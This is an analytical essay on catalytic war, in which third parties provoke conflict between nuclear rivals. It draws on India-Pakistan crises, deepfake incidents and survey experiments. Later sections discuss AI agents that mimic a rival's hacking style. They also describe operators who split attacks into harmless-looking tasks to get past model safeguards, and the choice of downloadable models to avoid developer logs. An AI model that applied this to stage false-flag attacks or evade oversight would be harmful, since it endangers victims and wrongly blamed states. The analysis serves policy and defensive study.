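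Respondents' support for retaliation fell as certainty about the culprit fell, which makes a provoker's task harder. But it fell less when the suspect was a rival than when it was an ally. This supports Kahn's worry about the obvious suspect, because people can still favor retaliating against an enemy on evidence they would find too weak against a friend.

This result is harder to apply to a real deception, because the respondents were given an accurate percentage. A victim that overlooks the possibility of forgery might tell its public that it is 95 per cent sure when it should be only 68 per cent sure. The public's sensible caution about weak evidence would then not protect the innocent country.

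The 2023 experiment by Hedgecock and Sukin varied an attack's method, scale and covertness, which they measured by the certainty and timing of attribution. They found high support for retaliation whatever the scale, and covertness had the largest effect on that support.

The same two researchers, Sukin and Hedgecock, later surveyed 735 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point for *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (2026). Each cadet read about a cross-border attack in Somalia that left four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians dead or wounded. Depending on the version, the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and the attack was either physical or a cyberattack.

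The version that named no sponsor is close to an anonymous attack. More than half the cadets who read it (141 of 245) guessed without evidence that a state was behind the group, which is what a provoker would hope for. Iran was the most common guess, with 44 cadets, followed by China with 29 and Russia with 20. The researchers had measured the cadets' views of Iran before the attack scenario, which may have brought that country to mind.

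They were far less ready to act on the guess. In this version, 72 per cent wanted to retaliate against the insurgents and only 8 per cent against the state they suspected. Even when the description named Iran as the group's sponsor, just 7 per cent chose a physical attack on Iran, compared with 27 per cent when the Iranian army had carried out the attack. Several cadets said that hitting the insurgents would send a message without risking a wider war.

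Sukin and Hedgecock's main finding, that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but less intense, is less reassuring. For example, 40.7 per cent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5 per cent after a physical one. Part of this gap comes from how they defined escalation. A physical response to a cyberattack counted as escalation, but cadets who read about a physical attack by the Iranian army had no higher step available. The researchers checked that the choices were not random. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54 per cent escalated, compared with the 43 per cent expected from random choice. For a provoker who wants two states at war, however, the low support for attacking the suspected sponsor matters more than the rate of escalation.

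None of these experiments included a third party trying to frame somebody, and cadets and members of the public do not decide whether to go to war. *Wargames as Data* (2023) points out that surveys are also a limited guide to real crises because respondents spend little time on the problem, tend to describe how they would like to behave, and face no opponent who reacts to their choices. Actual governments in a repeated conflict provide a harder test.

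### Four crises between India and Pakistan

Since India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, attacks on Indian targets have led to several military crises between them. The table compares four, including two in which India retaliated with air or missile strikes. Jaish-e-Mohammed and Lashkar-e-Taiba are militant groups based in Pakistan.

| Attack | Whom India blamed | India's military response | How far it went | What stopped it |
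|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament in New Delhi, 13 December 2001 | Lashkar-e-Taiba, Jaish-e-Mohammed and Pakistan | Mobilisation within days, no invasion | Ten-month standoff, with shelling in Kashmir | Pakistani promises to curb militants, American mediation |
| Mumbai, 26 to 29 November 2008 | Lashkar-e-Taiba, with help from inside Pakistan | None | Military alerts | Indian restraint, American diplomacy |
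| Pulwama in Kashmir, 14 February 2019 | Jaish-e-Mohammed and Pakistan | Air strike after 12 days | A Pakistani air strike and an air battle the next day | Pakistan's release of a captured pilot, foreign diplomacy |
| Pahalgam in Kashmir, 22 April 2025 | The Resistance Front, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Pakistan | Strikes after 15 days | Four days of missile, drone and air attacks | A ceasefire on 10 May, with the American role in dispute |

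In 2001 India accused Pakistan quickly but took about three weeks to move its main attacking forces to the border. By then American diplomats were at work, and on 12 January 2002 Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, publicly promised to stop militants from using Pakistani territory. An attack on an army camp at Kaluchak in May killed more than thirty people, including soldiers' families, and brought the two countries close to war again. Further Pakistani promises, relayed by the United States, helped calm that second crisis.

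The slow mobilisation worked as one of Kahn's stops, though India had not intended it to. Indian planners saw the slowness as a problem and developed a doctrine known as Cold Start, under which smaller forces would attack within days, before foreign governments could intervene. A country that blames delay for its failure to punish an attack may work hard to eliminate that delay.

The evidence was strongest after the 2008 Mumbai attack. Indian police captured one of the ten gunmen alive, and investigators had recordings of telephone calls between the attackers and their handlers in Pakistan. The attack killed 166 people, yet India did not strike Pakistan. Shivshankar Menon, then India's foreign secretary, later wrote that he had pressed for visible retaliation but had come to think restraint was the right choice.

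During that crisis, a hoax phone call provoked a military response. On 28 November, a caller posing as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. Within hours, Pakistan put its air force on high alert. A few conversations between governments were enough to expose the hoax. American officials contacted Mukherjee, who said he had made no such call. Pakistani press reports later named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison.

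In 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama. He was a local Kashmiri, but Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed the attack. Twelve days later Indian aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, in Pakistan proper. Pakistan launched its own air strike the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot, whom it released on 1 March. During the fighting Indian air defences shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing the six men on board and a civilian on the ground. The Indian air force took months to acknowledge publicly that its own missile was responsible.

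The attack at Pahalgam killed 26 civilians, most of them tourists. The Resistance Front, which India regards as a cover name for Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed responsibility and then withdrew the claim, saying hackers had posted it. Pakistan denied involvement and offered to take part in a neutral investigation. India did not accept, and on 7 May it struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. By 10 May each side had attacked the other's air bases, while fabricated videos of the fighting spread online. Indian forces announced they had killed three of the gunmen on 28 July, nearly twelve weeks after the strikes began.

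### What the crises can and cannot test

Nobody outside the groups and their alleged sponsors knows for certain what the attackers wanted or who gave the orders, so none of the four crises is a confirmed case of attempted catalytic war. They are still useful evidence about the third claim. India's decision to strike depended on what its leaders believed, so a forgery that produced the same belief would have led to the same decision. Time to think does not protect an innocent suspect if the accuser has already made up its mind. In both 2019 and 2025, Indian leaders had about two weeks, compared with minutes in a launch-on-warning decision. They used that time to prepare strikes and seek foreign support, and did not wait for an investigation that might have satisfied Pakistan or a neutral country.

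Stronger evidence did not lead to stronger retaliation either. In 2008 India had a captured attacker and recorded calls but did not respond militarily, while in 2025 it struck before it had caught any of the gunmen. Different governments, public anger and the memory of earlier restraint seem to explain more of the change than the quality of the evidence. After the 2025 fighting, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India would no longer distinguish between the masterminds of terrorism and a government that sponsors it. A group acting alone might benefit from that policy if India assumed a government had sponsored it.

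The crises are weaker evidence for the fourth claim, that the rival strikes back and the fighting grows. Pakistan struck back in 2019 and 2025, and the 2025 fighting was much larger. But a government that had sponsored an attack might expect retaliation and plan a limited reply, while one that knew it was innocent might be angrier, or more willing to share its records to prove it. Because Pakistan's role is disputed, its behaviour does not show how an innocent country would react.

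The choice of cases also exaggerates how easily attacks lead to crises. In July 2006 bombs on Mumbai's commuter trains killed about 200 people, and India responded by suspending talks. In February 2007 bombs killed 68 people, most of them Pakistanis, on the Samjhauta Express, a train travelling from Delhi towards Lahore. Early suspicion fell on militants based in Pakistan, but Indian investigators later charged Hindu extremists, and a court acquitted them in 2019. Relations had been improving, and Pakistan's foreign minister flew to Delhi as planned. Within three days of the bombing, the two governments had signed an agreement to reduce the risk from nuclear weapons accidents.

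## Forged media and data as the provocation

James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, bases the modern case for catalytic war on deceptions like the hoax call that alarmed Pakistan in 2008. Most of Kahn's provokers needed a nuclear weapon, but Johnson argues that a provoker today may need only to influence what decision-makers believe.

Johnson's summary of the argument for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes three changes. Officials receive more data than they can check. The systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry launch orders are becoming more automated, which gives intruders more ways in and makes operators more inclined to trust a machine's output. AI also makes it easier to fabricate sound and pictures of events that never happened. Johnson adds that whether people accept a fake depends less on how gullible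 they are than on what they already believe. Rivals in a crisis already believe the worst of each other, so they are more likely to accept a fake that fits that belief.

Cheap forgery mostly strengthens the first of the four claims in the chain. A video costs less than a bomb, and a government that catches the forger will probably punish it less than it would punish the destroyer of a city. But a video is much less likely to start a war. A provoker might make up for that by trying often. If each fake had one chance in a thousand of causing a war, a thousand independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, though, because officials who have seen hundreds of fakes will distrust the next one. Cheap forgery also doesn't make provocation worthwhile for a provoker that the war itself would ruin.

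### Johnson's three scenarios

In the first of Johnson's fictional scenarios, a non-state group manipulates data or spoofs systems in two nuclear-armed states, and each state blames the other. One of them believes an attack is coming and strikes first, which looks to the other like unprovoked aggression. This double-sided provocation depends most on the second claim, that the victim blames its rival. Johnson thinks leaders in a crisis would be too ready to assume the worst to investigate properly. The scenario also relies heavily on the first claim. Johnson concedes that hacking early-warning satellites and radars is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, though he expects AI to make it easier.

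The next scenario requires less skill from the third party, which floods social media and open mapping platforms with false satellite images and location data that seem to show State A moving its mobile nuclear missile launchers. State B cannot tell whether the reports are true but, under pressure from its commanders, launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike. Johnson's heading refers to cyberterrorism against a nuclear early-warning system, but nobody in the scenario attacks such a system. Nobody has attacked B either, so B is wrong about what A is going to do, not about what A has done. The scenario depends almost entirely on the third claim, because B has to go to war over pictures it could not verify. Johnson allows that software might expose the forgery, or that A might reassure B through diplomats.

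The last scenario involves a deepfake, a recording or image that AI has fabricated or altered to show real people doing something they never did. State A hires hackers to fake a video of State B's senior commanders plotting a strike on State C and leak it into C's AI-assisted intelligence system. C attacks B, which escalates because it fears losing its leaders and its chance to act first. The second claim depends on C trusting the channel that delivered the video. The scenario explains the fourth claim, that the rival strikes back, more fully than the other scenarios do. It is weakest on the first claim, because A has territory to lose and any hacker it hires could expose it.

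Under the last section's rule for striking first, a government with vulnerable forces strikes once it thinks an attack is more than 40 per cent likely, while one with survivable forces waits until 95 per cent. Suppose C thinks an attack is 20 per cent likely before it sees such a video. If C gives the video the same weight as the hard-to-forge recording in the attribution example, its estimate rises to 78 per cent, and it would strike if its forces were vulnerable. If C gives the video only the weight of the easily forged clue, because many people could have made it, the estimate rises to 26 per cent and C would wait. With survivable forces, C would wait in both cases.

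All three stories show a possible path to war without showing that anyone is likely to take it. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) acknowledged that his arguments were "mostly deductive" because there is so little evidence about nuclear escalation. Neither of the two scenarios in his later *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) involves a third party. In one, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel, and the AI command systems on both sides recommend one countermeasure after another, leading to a limited nuclear exchange within 48 hours.

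### The minister who answered a fake threat

Johnson's best real example is a false news story that involved no AI. On 20 December 2016, a website called AWD News reported that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story's first paragraph named the minister as Moshe Ya'alon, who had left that post in May. Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, still believed the report, and on 23 December he wrote on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too".

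Israel's defence ministry replied the next day that the story was "entirely false", according to The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*. A senior official at Pakistan's foreign ministry saw risk both in social media, which let people respond without thinking, and in Asif's apparent failure to consult anyone. Asif later deleted the tweet.

The story's link to Iran took much longer to emerge. Reuters' *How Iran Spreads Disinformation Around The World* (2018) identified AWD News as one of more than 70 websites linked to an online agency that gave Tehran as its headquarters. Reuters could not determine whether Iran's government was responsible. Asif learned of the Iranian connection only when Reuters contacted him, almost two years after his tweet.

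This is the closest documented case to Johnson's idea. An outsider invented a threat from one nuclear power, and a minister of another responded with a nuclear warning. The outsider's motive is less clear. The websites routinely promoted Iran's government and attacked Israel, so the writers may only have wanted to make Israel look dangerous. Pakistan and Israel were not in a crisis, and there is no sign that either moved forces. NTI's *Fake news, real consequences* raises the concern that the same mistake could happen during a diplomatic crisis.

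The forgery was also crude. It appeared on a site with about 12,000 visitors a month, and anyone who knew the name of Israel's defence minister could have spotted the error. Better technology would not have made it more effective on Asif, who seems not to have checked it.

### Fakes from four wars

Synthetic media (video, audio, images or text that AI has generated or altered) has since become a normal part of war. On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons. The same day, Zelensky denied that it was real. Nobody has publicly established who made it, and there is no record of any unit surrendering because of it.

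A deepfake of Vladimir Putin had more effect on the public. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) says that in 2023 it led people to believe he had interrupted state television to declare a full mobilisation. *AI in nuclear decision making* (Uttryck Magazine, 2025) describes a fake of Putin declaring martial law on hacked Russian channels, and says some Russians followed its evacuation orders.

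During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fake video showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. It spread on 8 May, a day after India's first strikes. At least four Indian news outlets, including The Times of India, reported the admission as fact and then deleted or rewrote their stories, as Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* documented. Pakistan's state broadcaster rejected the video, according to Dawn, and fact-checkers had exposed it by the next day. Its maker is unknown, and there is no sign that an Indian official acted on it.

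The video would have been an odd choice of provocation. The fake Chaudhry admitted a defeat and then said that Pakistan wanted "stability and peace", so an Indian who believed him had less reason to demand further strikes.

Officials also spread falsehoods without AI. The real Chaudhry said on national television that Indian missiles had struck Indian territory, a claim Indian authorities and fact-checkers rejected, according to the Indian outlet Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025).

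A month later, during the war between Israel and Iran, Pakistan had to deny another nuclear threat against Israel. Dawn's *Disinfo on nuclear backing for Iran swiftly dispelled* describes as AI-generated a video in which an Iranian general said that Pakistan had promised to retaliate against Israel with nuclear weapons on Iran's behalf. Viewers noticed the watermark of Veo, Google's video generator, only after the clip had gone viral. This time Asif, who was defence minister again, was among those who denied the threat.

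The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 produced far more fakes. The New York Times identified over 110 different AI-generated images and videos in two weeks (Thompson, 2026, *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*). One came from the Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, which posted satellite pictures of an American radar in Qatar before and after its supposed destruction. The German broadcaster DW found that the pictures showed an American naval base in Bahrain, and that the "before" picture matched a year-old Google Earth image. By then the post had more than 950,000 views.

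President Donald Trump saw fake footage of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire and phoned a general to ask about it. The general told him that nobody had fired a shot at the ship, according to Trump's account in Yeni Safak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier*. Fact-checkers had already traced one clip of the burning carrier to an old video game.

| Forgery | Maker | Who took it seriously | First denial or exposure | What officials did |
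|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli nuclear threat to Pakistan, December 2016 | A website in an Iran-linked network | Pakistan's defence minister | Four days after publication | He issued a nuclear warning and later deleted it |
| Zelensky's call to surrender, March 2022 | Unknown | Many people shared it, with no known surrenders | The same day | Zelensky denied it |
| Pakistani spokesman's admission, May 2025 | Unknown | At least four Indian news outlets | The same day | Pakistan's state broadcaster rejected it |
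| Pakistani nuclear promise to Iran, June 2025 | Unknown | Social media users and many Indian news outlets | Within days | Pakistani ministers denied it |
| Burning American carrier, March 2026 | Unknown | Trump, at least enough to ask | The day the claim spread | Trump telephoned a general |

### Propaganda by the combatants

Most of these fakes served a side that was already fighting, rather than an outsider trying to start a war. A faked surrender or victory may prolong a war or help to win it. Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that Iran had released AI-generated images through state-affiliated channels during the 2026 war. Iran's enemies have used similar methods. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) concluded that an Israeli government body or a contractor working closely with it most likely ran an online influence campaign against the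 Iranian government, centred on the 2025 war.

Other fakes are made for money. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* points out that X and other platforms pay users according to how many people see their posts, so somebody with no interest in the war can earn money by posting a fake explosion.

Forged material can also serve as a pretext. In October 2022 Russia accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises Polina Sinovets's argument that Putin used deepfakes and other falsehoods to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance. If she is right, the accusation belongs with Gleiwitz and Mainila, because Russia was preparing an excuse for its own decision.

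Allegations of third-party provocation have come from interested parties. After the June 2025 rumour about Pakistan's nuclear promise, The Media Line's *Pakistan Denies Rumors of Nuclear Strike Against Israel* quoted a Pakistani security official as saying that Indian social media activists were "trying to drag Pakistan into a war". If that were true and the activists wanted fighting, it would fit the definition of a catalytic provocation. In March 2026, Associated Press of Pakistan's *Disinfo campaign busted* accused Indian and Afghan operators of posing as Iranians and spreading a story that Pakistan had betrayed Iran. DFRAC's *From Fake Tweets to Global Headlines* makes the reverse accusation, that Pakistani accounts tried to set Iran against India in 2025.

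India and Pakistan had just fought each other, and each has an obvious interest in portraying the other as a troublemaker. None of these campaigns appears to have led any government to move troops. The 2008 hoax call had a greater effect using only a voice on a telephone, and AI has made that kind of deception easier. Baig recounts in *Deepfakes, nuclear weapons* that in 2025 somebody imitated the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to try to get information from his counterparts.

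### How well people and software detect fakes

People are poor at spotting deepfakes without help. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues analysed the results of 56 papers and found that people's average accuracy was about 56 per cent, not reliably better than guessing. Professionals also make mistakes, particularly when a picture comes from a supplier they trust. During the 2026 war, photo agencies passed manipulated and fake images to newsrooms across Europe. ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, removed about 1,000 pictures related to Iran from its database because it suspected that AI had altered some of them, DW reported.

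Detection software did fairly well on the Chaudhry video. Alt News used a tool that rated the audio 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated but the visuals only 3 per cent, which was consistent with a real press conference and a fake voice. NewsMeter's *Pakistan’s General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets* reported that five of seven detection models classified the audio as synthetic with high confidence. An official who had used only one of the other two might have reached a different conclusion.

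Deepfake detectors do worse on new material than in their makers' tests. In 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues tried open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online the previous year, and scores on a standard measure were 45 to 50 per cent lower than on older tests. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Detectors also flag genuine pictures as fake, which in a crisis could lead a government to dismiss a true warning.

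A provoker can also test a forgery before using it. A detector might catch 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine recordings. If an analyst thinks a recording is equally likely to be real or fake, and the detector does not flag it, the chance that it is fake should fall to about 10 per cent. But if the provoker has the same detector and would have altered any fake until it passed, the analyst learns almost nothing from the result, and the chance is still about 50 per cent.

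Ordinary checking did as much as the detectors to expose these fakes. For *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, Chatterjee searched for matching images and found the December 2024 press conference from which the forger had taken the pictures. The Bahrain satellite image also had an original, and it carried a hidden watermark showing that Google's AI had generated at least part of it. A fake secret recording of commanders talking, like the one in Johnson's last scenario, would be harder to check this way. If the forger made it from scratch, there would be no original to find, and investigators would have to show that the commanders were somewhere else that day.

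An event can be real even if a picture of it is forged. Genuine satellite images in AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (2026) show damage to the Bahrain base, including to a white dome that appears in the faked picture.

### The case for trusting sensors over video

Johnson's critics point out that governments do not decide on nuclear war by watching social media, which is a good answer to much of this. The United States looks for missile attacks with infrared satellites and radar, and a forged video cannot produce the heat of a rocket engine or a track on a radar screen. Governments with spy satellites can also compare a suspicious picture with their own images. A good source can quickly correct a bad one. Trump had seen what looked like the carrier burning, and he learned from one telephone call that it was not.

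That case was easy to check because the American navy knows whether its own ships are on fire. A government trying to find out what a rival is doing has less evidence, especially if it owns few satellites. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reported that the satellite company Planet Labs extended the delay on its images of the region from four days to two weeks during the 2026 war, which made it harder for outsiders to check claims. Johnson thinks the danger is greater for countries that have weaker warning and command systems or fear for their survival, and names North Korea, Pakistan and India.

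Sensors are also much better at finding missiles than at revealing plans. Governments rely on intercepted conversations, informants and public statements to judge what a rival intends, and a forger can imitate all of these. Dumbacher writes that American officials checking a warning of attack would look at recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news, as well as satellite data. Public material therefore has some influence even in a well-equipped country, though it would have to contradict the sensors to cause a launch by itself. She also notes that an American president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, so a deception might need to last only a few minutes.

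The objection is even weaker when a government wants to punish its rival and does not fear an imminent attack. India, for example, could not use radar to find out who had sent the gunmen to Pahalgam.

### Public pressure

Even if officials recognise a fake, voters might believe it and demand action. In May 2025 an Indian account with a large following urged people to spread any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false", according to Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025). The London Story, a civil society organisation, found that X and Facebook had become "drivers of nationalist incitement" in both countries, according to *How social media lies fuelled a rush to war*.

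It is hard to show that the fakes changed any decision. India's leaders decided to strike after a real massacre, and the Chaudhry video appeared only after the strikes had begun. The two governments also agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May, when false reports of victories were widespread. Fakes may have made it harder for leaders to stop, but so far there is clearer evidence of public anger than of either government giving in to it.

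### Forgeries inside intelligence analysis

Johnson's deepfake reaches State C through its intelligence system rather than social media. The European photo agencies are a small-scale example of how this could work. An editor who would have questioned a picture from an anonymous account accepted it from a supplier because the supplier was supposed to have checked it. An intelligence analyst might accept a summary from an AI tool in the same way, without asking where each item came from. If the tool found the same forgery on three websites and counted it as three independent reports, it would repeat the error that turned one weak clue into odds of more than 4,000 to 1.

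Armed forces are adopting such tools quickly. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense introduced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its employees AI tools. Dumbacher cites research in which people with average knowledge of AI tended to defer to a machine's output instead of checking it, even on questions of national security. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may create "false confidence" in the information that leaders receive, even if humans still decide whether to launch. No public case has yet shown a forgery passing through an AI tool into a warning to a head of government, though such a case would probably be secret.

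A provoker could also try to exhaust analysts with false leads. Herbert Lin, who defined catalytic escalation in 2012, returned to the subject in 2026 with scenarios about Taiwan, North Korea and a NATO exercise. Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment might lead to an increased* (2026) includes his description of a flood of "plausible but false leads" that analysts must treat as potentially meaningful. AI can help sort the leads as well as produce them, so the outcome depends on which side uses it better. A flood would help a provoker most in the hours after a real attack, when analysts are already short of time.

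### When nobody believes a true denial

Once people know that anything can be faked, they start to reject real material too. During the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, social media users wrongly labelled authentic photographs as fakes, according to EDMO's *The first AI war*. In 2026, Trump also called pictures of a huge rally for Iran's new supreme leader "totally AI-generated" and said the event had never taken place, although The Express Tribune's *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (2026) describes supporters gathering in Tehran.

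This matters for a country that a provoker has framed, because it must prove its innocence quickly, and true evidence is less likely to stop a war if a guilty country could have forged it. In the earlier example, the victim is 60 per cent sure that its rival attacked it with a missile from a submarine. The rival then releases video of all its submarines in port that day. If an innocent rival would have a 0.7 probability of producing such a video and a guilty one only 0.05, the victim's suspicion should fall to about 10 per cent. If AI raises the guilty rival's probability of producing a convincing video to 0.5, suspicion should fall only to 52 per cent.

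Distrust of recordings also hurts the provoker, because a government that doubts every recording will doubt a forged one. A deepfake alone is therefore probably a poor way to start a war in peacetime. After a real attack, though, a government that trusts no new evidence is left with its existing suspicion, which usually falls on its main rival.

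## AI agents that act in a rival's name

A provoker could use an AI agent to carry out a real attack in a rival's name, instead of forging a recording of one. An agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using software tools, with little or no human direction. It could break into a victim's computers while copying the habits of the rival's hackers. Being skeptical of videos would not protect the victim, because the damage would be real and there would be evidence against the rival.

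AI agents mostly give a provoker more means to act and make the victim more likely to blame its rival. They do less to make the victim strike before anyone finds the error. Cyberattacks seem to arouse less demand for retaliation than physical attacks, and an agent that works only through computer networks cannot plant a bomb. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) expected AI to increase both the number of attempts at catastrophic terrorism and the share that succeed. They were less sure that the attacks would be more severe, because acting in the physical world would still be difficult.

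### Cheaper attempts and fewer accomplices

In the earlier worked example, T stood for the resources an attempt required, apart from any expected punishment. Agents reduce T. That changes little for a government, which has more to fear from the punishment, but it could matter a lot to a small group that accepts the risk and cannot afford skilled hackers. Lohn expects AI to give such groups expertise they lack, while also helping their targets repair weak software. He describes a possible sequence in which defenders have the advantage when AI on both sides is reliable, attackers gain it when AI reaches expert level, and defenders regain it when superhuman AI helps them build systems that even superhuman attackers struggle to enter.

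*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, estimates that a team of half a dozen mathematicians might cost a million dollars to produce one long-shot idea for breaking codes. AI could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At that price, an attempt is worth making even if its chance of success is a tiny fraction of a good human team's.

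Their argument applies to problems where it is easy to check whether an attempt has worked. Breaking into a network is often such a problem, because the agent either gets in or does not, so agents can easily search for a way in. They cannot search in the same way for a provocation that starts a war, because the provoker can test a plan only by trying it on the victim, who may notice.

Agents might also help with secrecy by replacing some of the people who would have to keep quiet about a plot. Kempkey and colleagues write that AI can offer a plotter the adaptable guidance of a human adviser and "the operational security of working alone". With fewer accomplices, fewer people could confess or defect, which lowers q, the chance of identification. In the earlier example, though, q had to fall below one in 200, and a state can also be identified in ways that don't involve accomplices.

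### Copying another group's style

The less a person does in an attack, the fewer clues connect that person to it. Lohn adds that if Russian and Chinese hackers use the same AI to write a script, the script becomes less useful for telling them apart. An attacker could also direct the AI to imitate another group, making the attack a false flag.

Suppose investigators find code in the style of the rival's best-known hackers. In the past, they might have expected to find it with probability 0.7 if the rival was guilty and 0.1 if a third party was, since few outsiders could copy the style well. Finding it would raise the probability that the rival was guilty from 0.6 to 0.91. If AI lets many more attackers copy the style, the 0.1 might rise to 0.5, and the same find should raise the probability of the rival's guilt only to 0.68. Investigators who kept using 0.1 would make the same mistake as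 a victim that forgets about forgery, though theirs would be more excusable because the figure was right until the technology changed.

Generous and colleagues list the loss of confident attribution among the ways AI could undermine deterrence, because an aggressor holds back only if it thinks it might get caught. This loss would encourage many kinds of attack, but a catalytic provoker still needs the victim to confidently blame the wrong party. Once investigators know that any group's style is easy to copy, they should stop relying on style. That could leave a victim with only its original suspicion, as with recordings that nobody trusts. Kempkey and colleagues note a similar two-sided effect in proxy wars, where AI makes it easier to deny involvement but deniability may also help keep a conflict small.

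### What an agent cannot hide

Lohn expects many clues to remain even if AI conducts an entire attack, including motive, the location and ownership of the computers used, and the communications of leaders or commanders. Somebody has to choose the target and pay for the servers. A head of government who wants to frame a neighbour still has to tell someone to do it, and an informant may hear the order.

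Lohn suggests that defenders could question a captured agent, or watch it in a sealed test system, to work out whether its owner sent it to spy or to do damage. He doubts that the answer would be very reassuring, since the owner could probably update the agent or replace it with a more aggressive one. A captured agent's confession about who sent it is also easy to forge, because a provoker could leave behind an agent with instructions to claim that it worked for the rival.

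Investigators can use AI too. Lohn thinks it may find connections across more data than people could examine, which could shorten the months or years that attribution can take now. He sees the delay as a problem partly because public outrage may soften before the culprit is known. But an innocent country under suspicion would benefit if outrage softened, and a faster judgement would help it only if the judgement were correct.

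### Company records and downloadable models

How much evidence an agent leaves depends partly on who runs the underlying model. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can record which account sent each request, what it asked for and when. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with suitable computers can then download the model and run it privately. The developer receives no requests to record, so the user, who in a plot would be the provoker, controls any logs.

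Logs from a hosted model could be unusually good evidence because they may contain the attacker's instructions. A request to make an attack look like another country's work would be direct evidence of an attempt to frame that country. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 0.6 probability that the rival was responsible and a 0.4 probability that a third party was. Suppose also that they would find such a request with probability 0.3 if a third party was responsible and 0.02 if the rival was. The second figure is above zero because a guilty rival might plant a request to seem framed. Finding one would lower the probability that the rival was responsible from 0.6 to 0.09.

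But a log identifies an account, and the person behind it may have used a false name or somebody else's details. Users can also disguise their purpose. In the espionage campaign described below, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. The victim may not trust the developer's records if the developer is based in the rival's country, and investigators may never see them if it is based in the provoker's country. Lohn is somewhat more hopeful about stopping terrorists, because even companies in rival nations might agree to block them.

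Finding nothing in the logs is much less informative. It suggests that the attacker ran a downloaded model, which either the rival or a third party could have done. Unless one of them was more likely to use a hosted model, this finding should not change how strongly each is suspected.

A provoker may therefore have to choose between a stronger model that leaves records and a weaker one that does not. How much capability it gives up by choosing secrecy depends on how far downloadable models lag behind. Generous and colleagues judged in 2025 that open models were "not far behind" those of the leading companies and that the safeguards on models were easy to break. A provoker might therefore only have to wait for a downloadable model that is good enough. All the dangers Kempkey and colleagues describe depend on weaker states and armed groups getting capable AI, perhaps through downloadable models,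 but they do not try to forecast when that will happen.

### The arithmetic of a hundred attempts

If a provocation has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a war, and attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

For 100 attempts this comes to about 39 per cent, and after 139 attempts a war is more likely than not. Few human teams could stage a hundred convincing provocations, so the calculation matters more with AI agents.

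Independence means that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened to the others. One reason to doubt it is that 0.5 per cent may be an average over facts the provoker does not know. Perhaps nine governments in ten would never go to war over such an incident, while the tenth would do so one time in twenty. A single attempt on a government picked at random then has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a war. But a hundred attempts on that same government have only about a 10 per cent chance, because it is probably one of those that would never go to war over such an incident.

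Each attempt might also reveal to the victim that a third party is staging the incidents, even if nobody can tell who it is. If the victim then stops blaming its rival, every later attempt will fail. The table shows the provoker's chance of success on that assumption, still assuming that each attempt before exposure has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a war.

| Chance that an attempt exposes the scheme | War after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
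|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 18% | 20% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 9% | 9% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

If each attempt has a chance s of starting a war and a chance e of being exposed, the total chance of war cannot exceed s / (s + e). At a 5 per cent risk of exposure, this limit is about 9 per cent, and the provoker has almost reached it by the hundredth attempt. After that, disguising the agents better would raise the chance of war more than adding another thousand of them.

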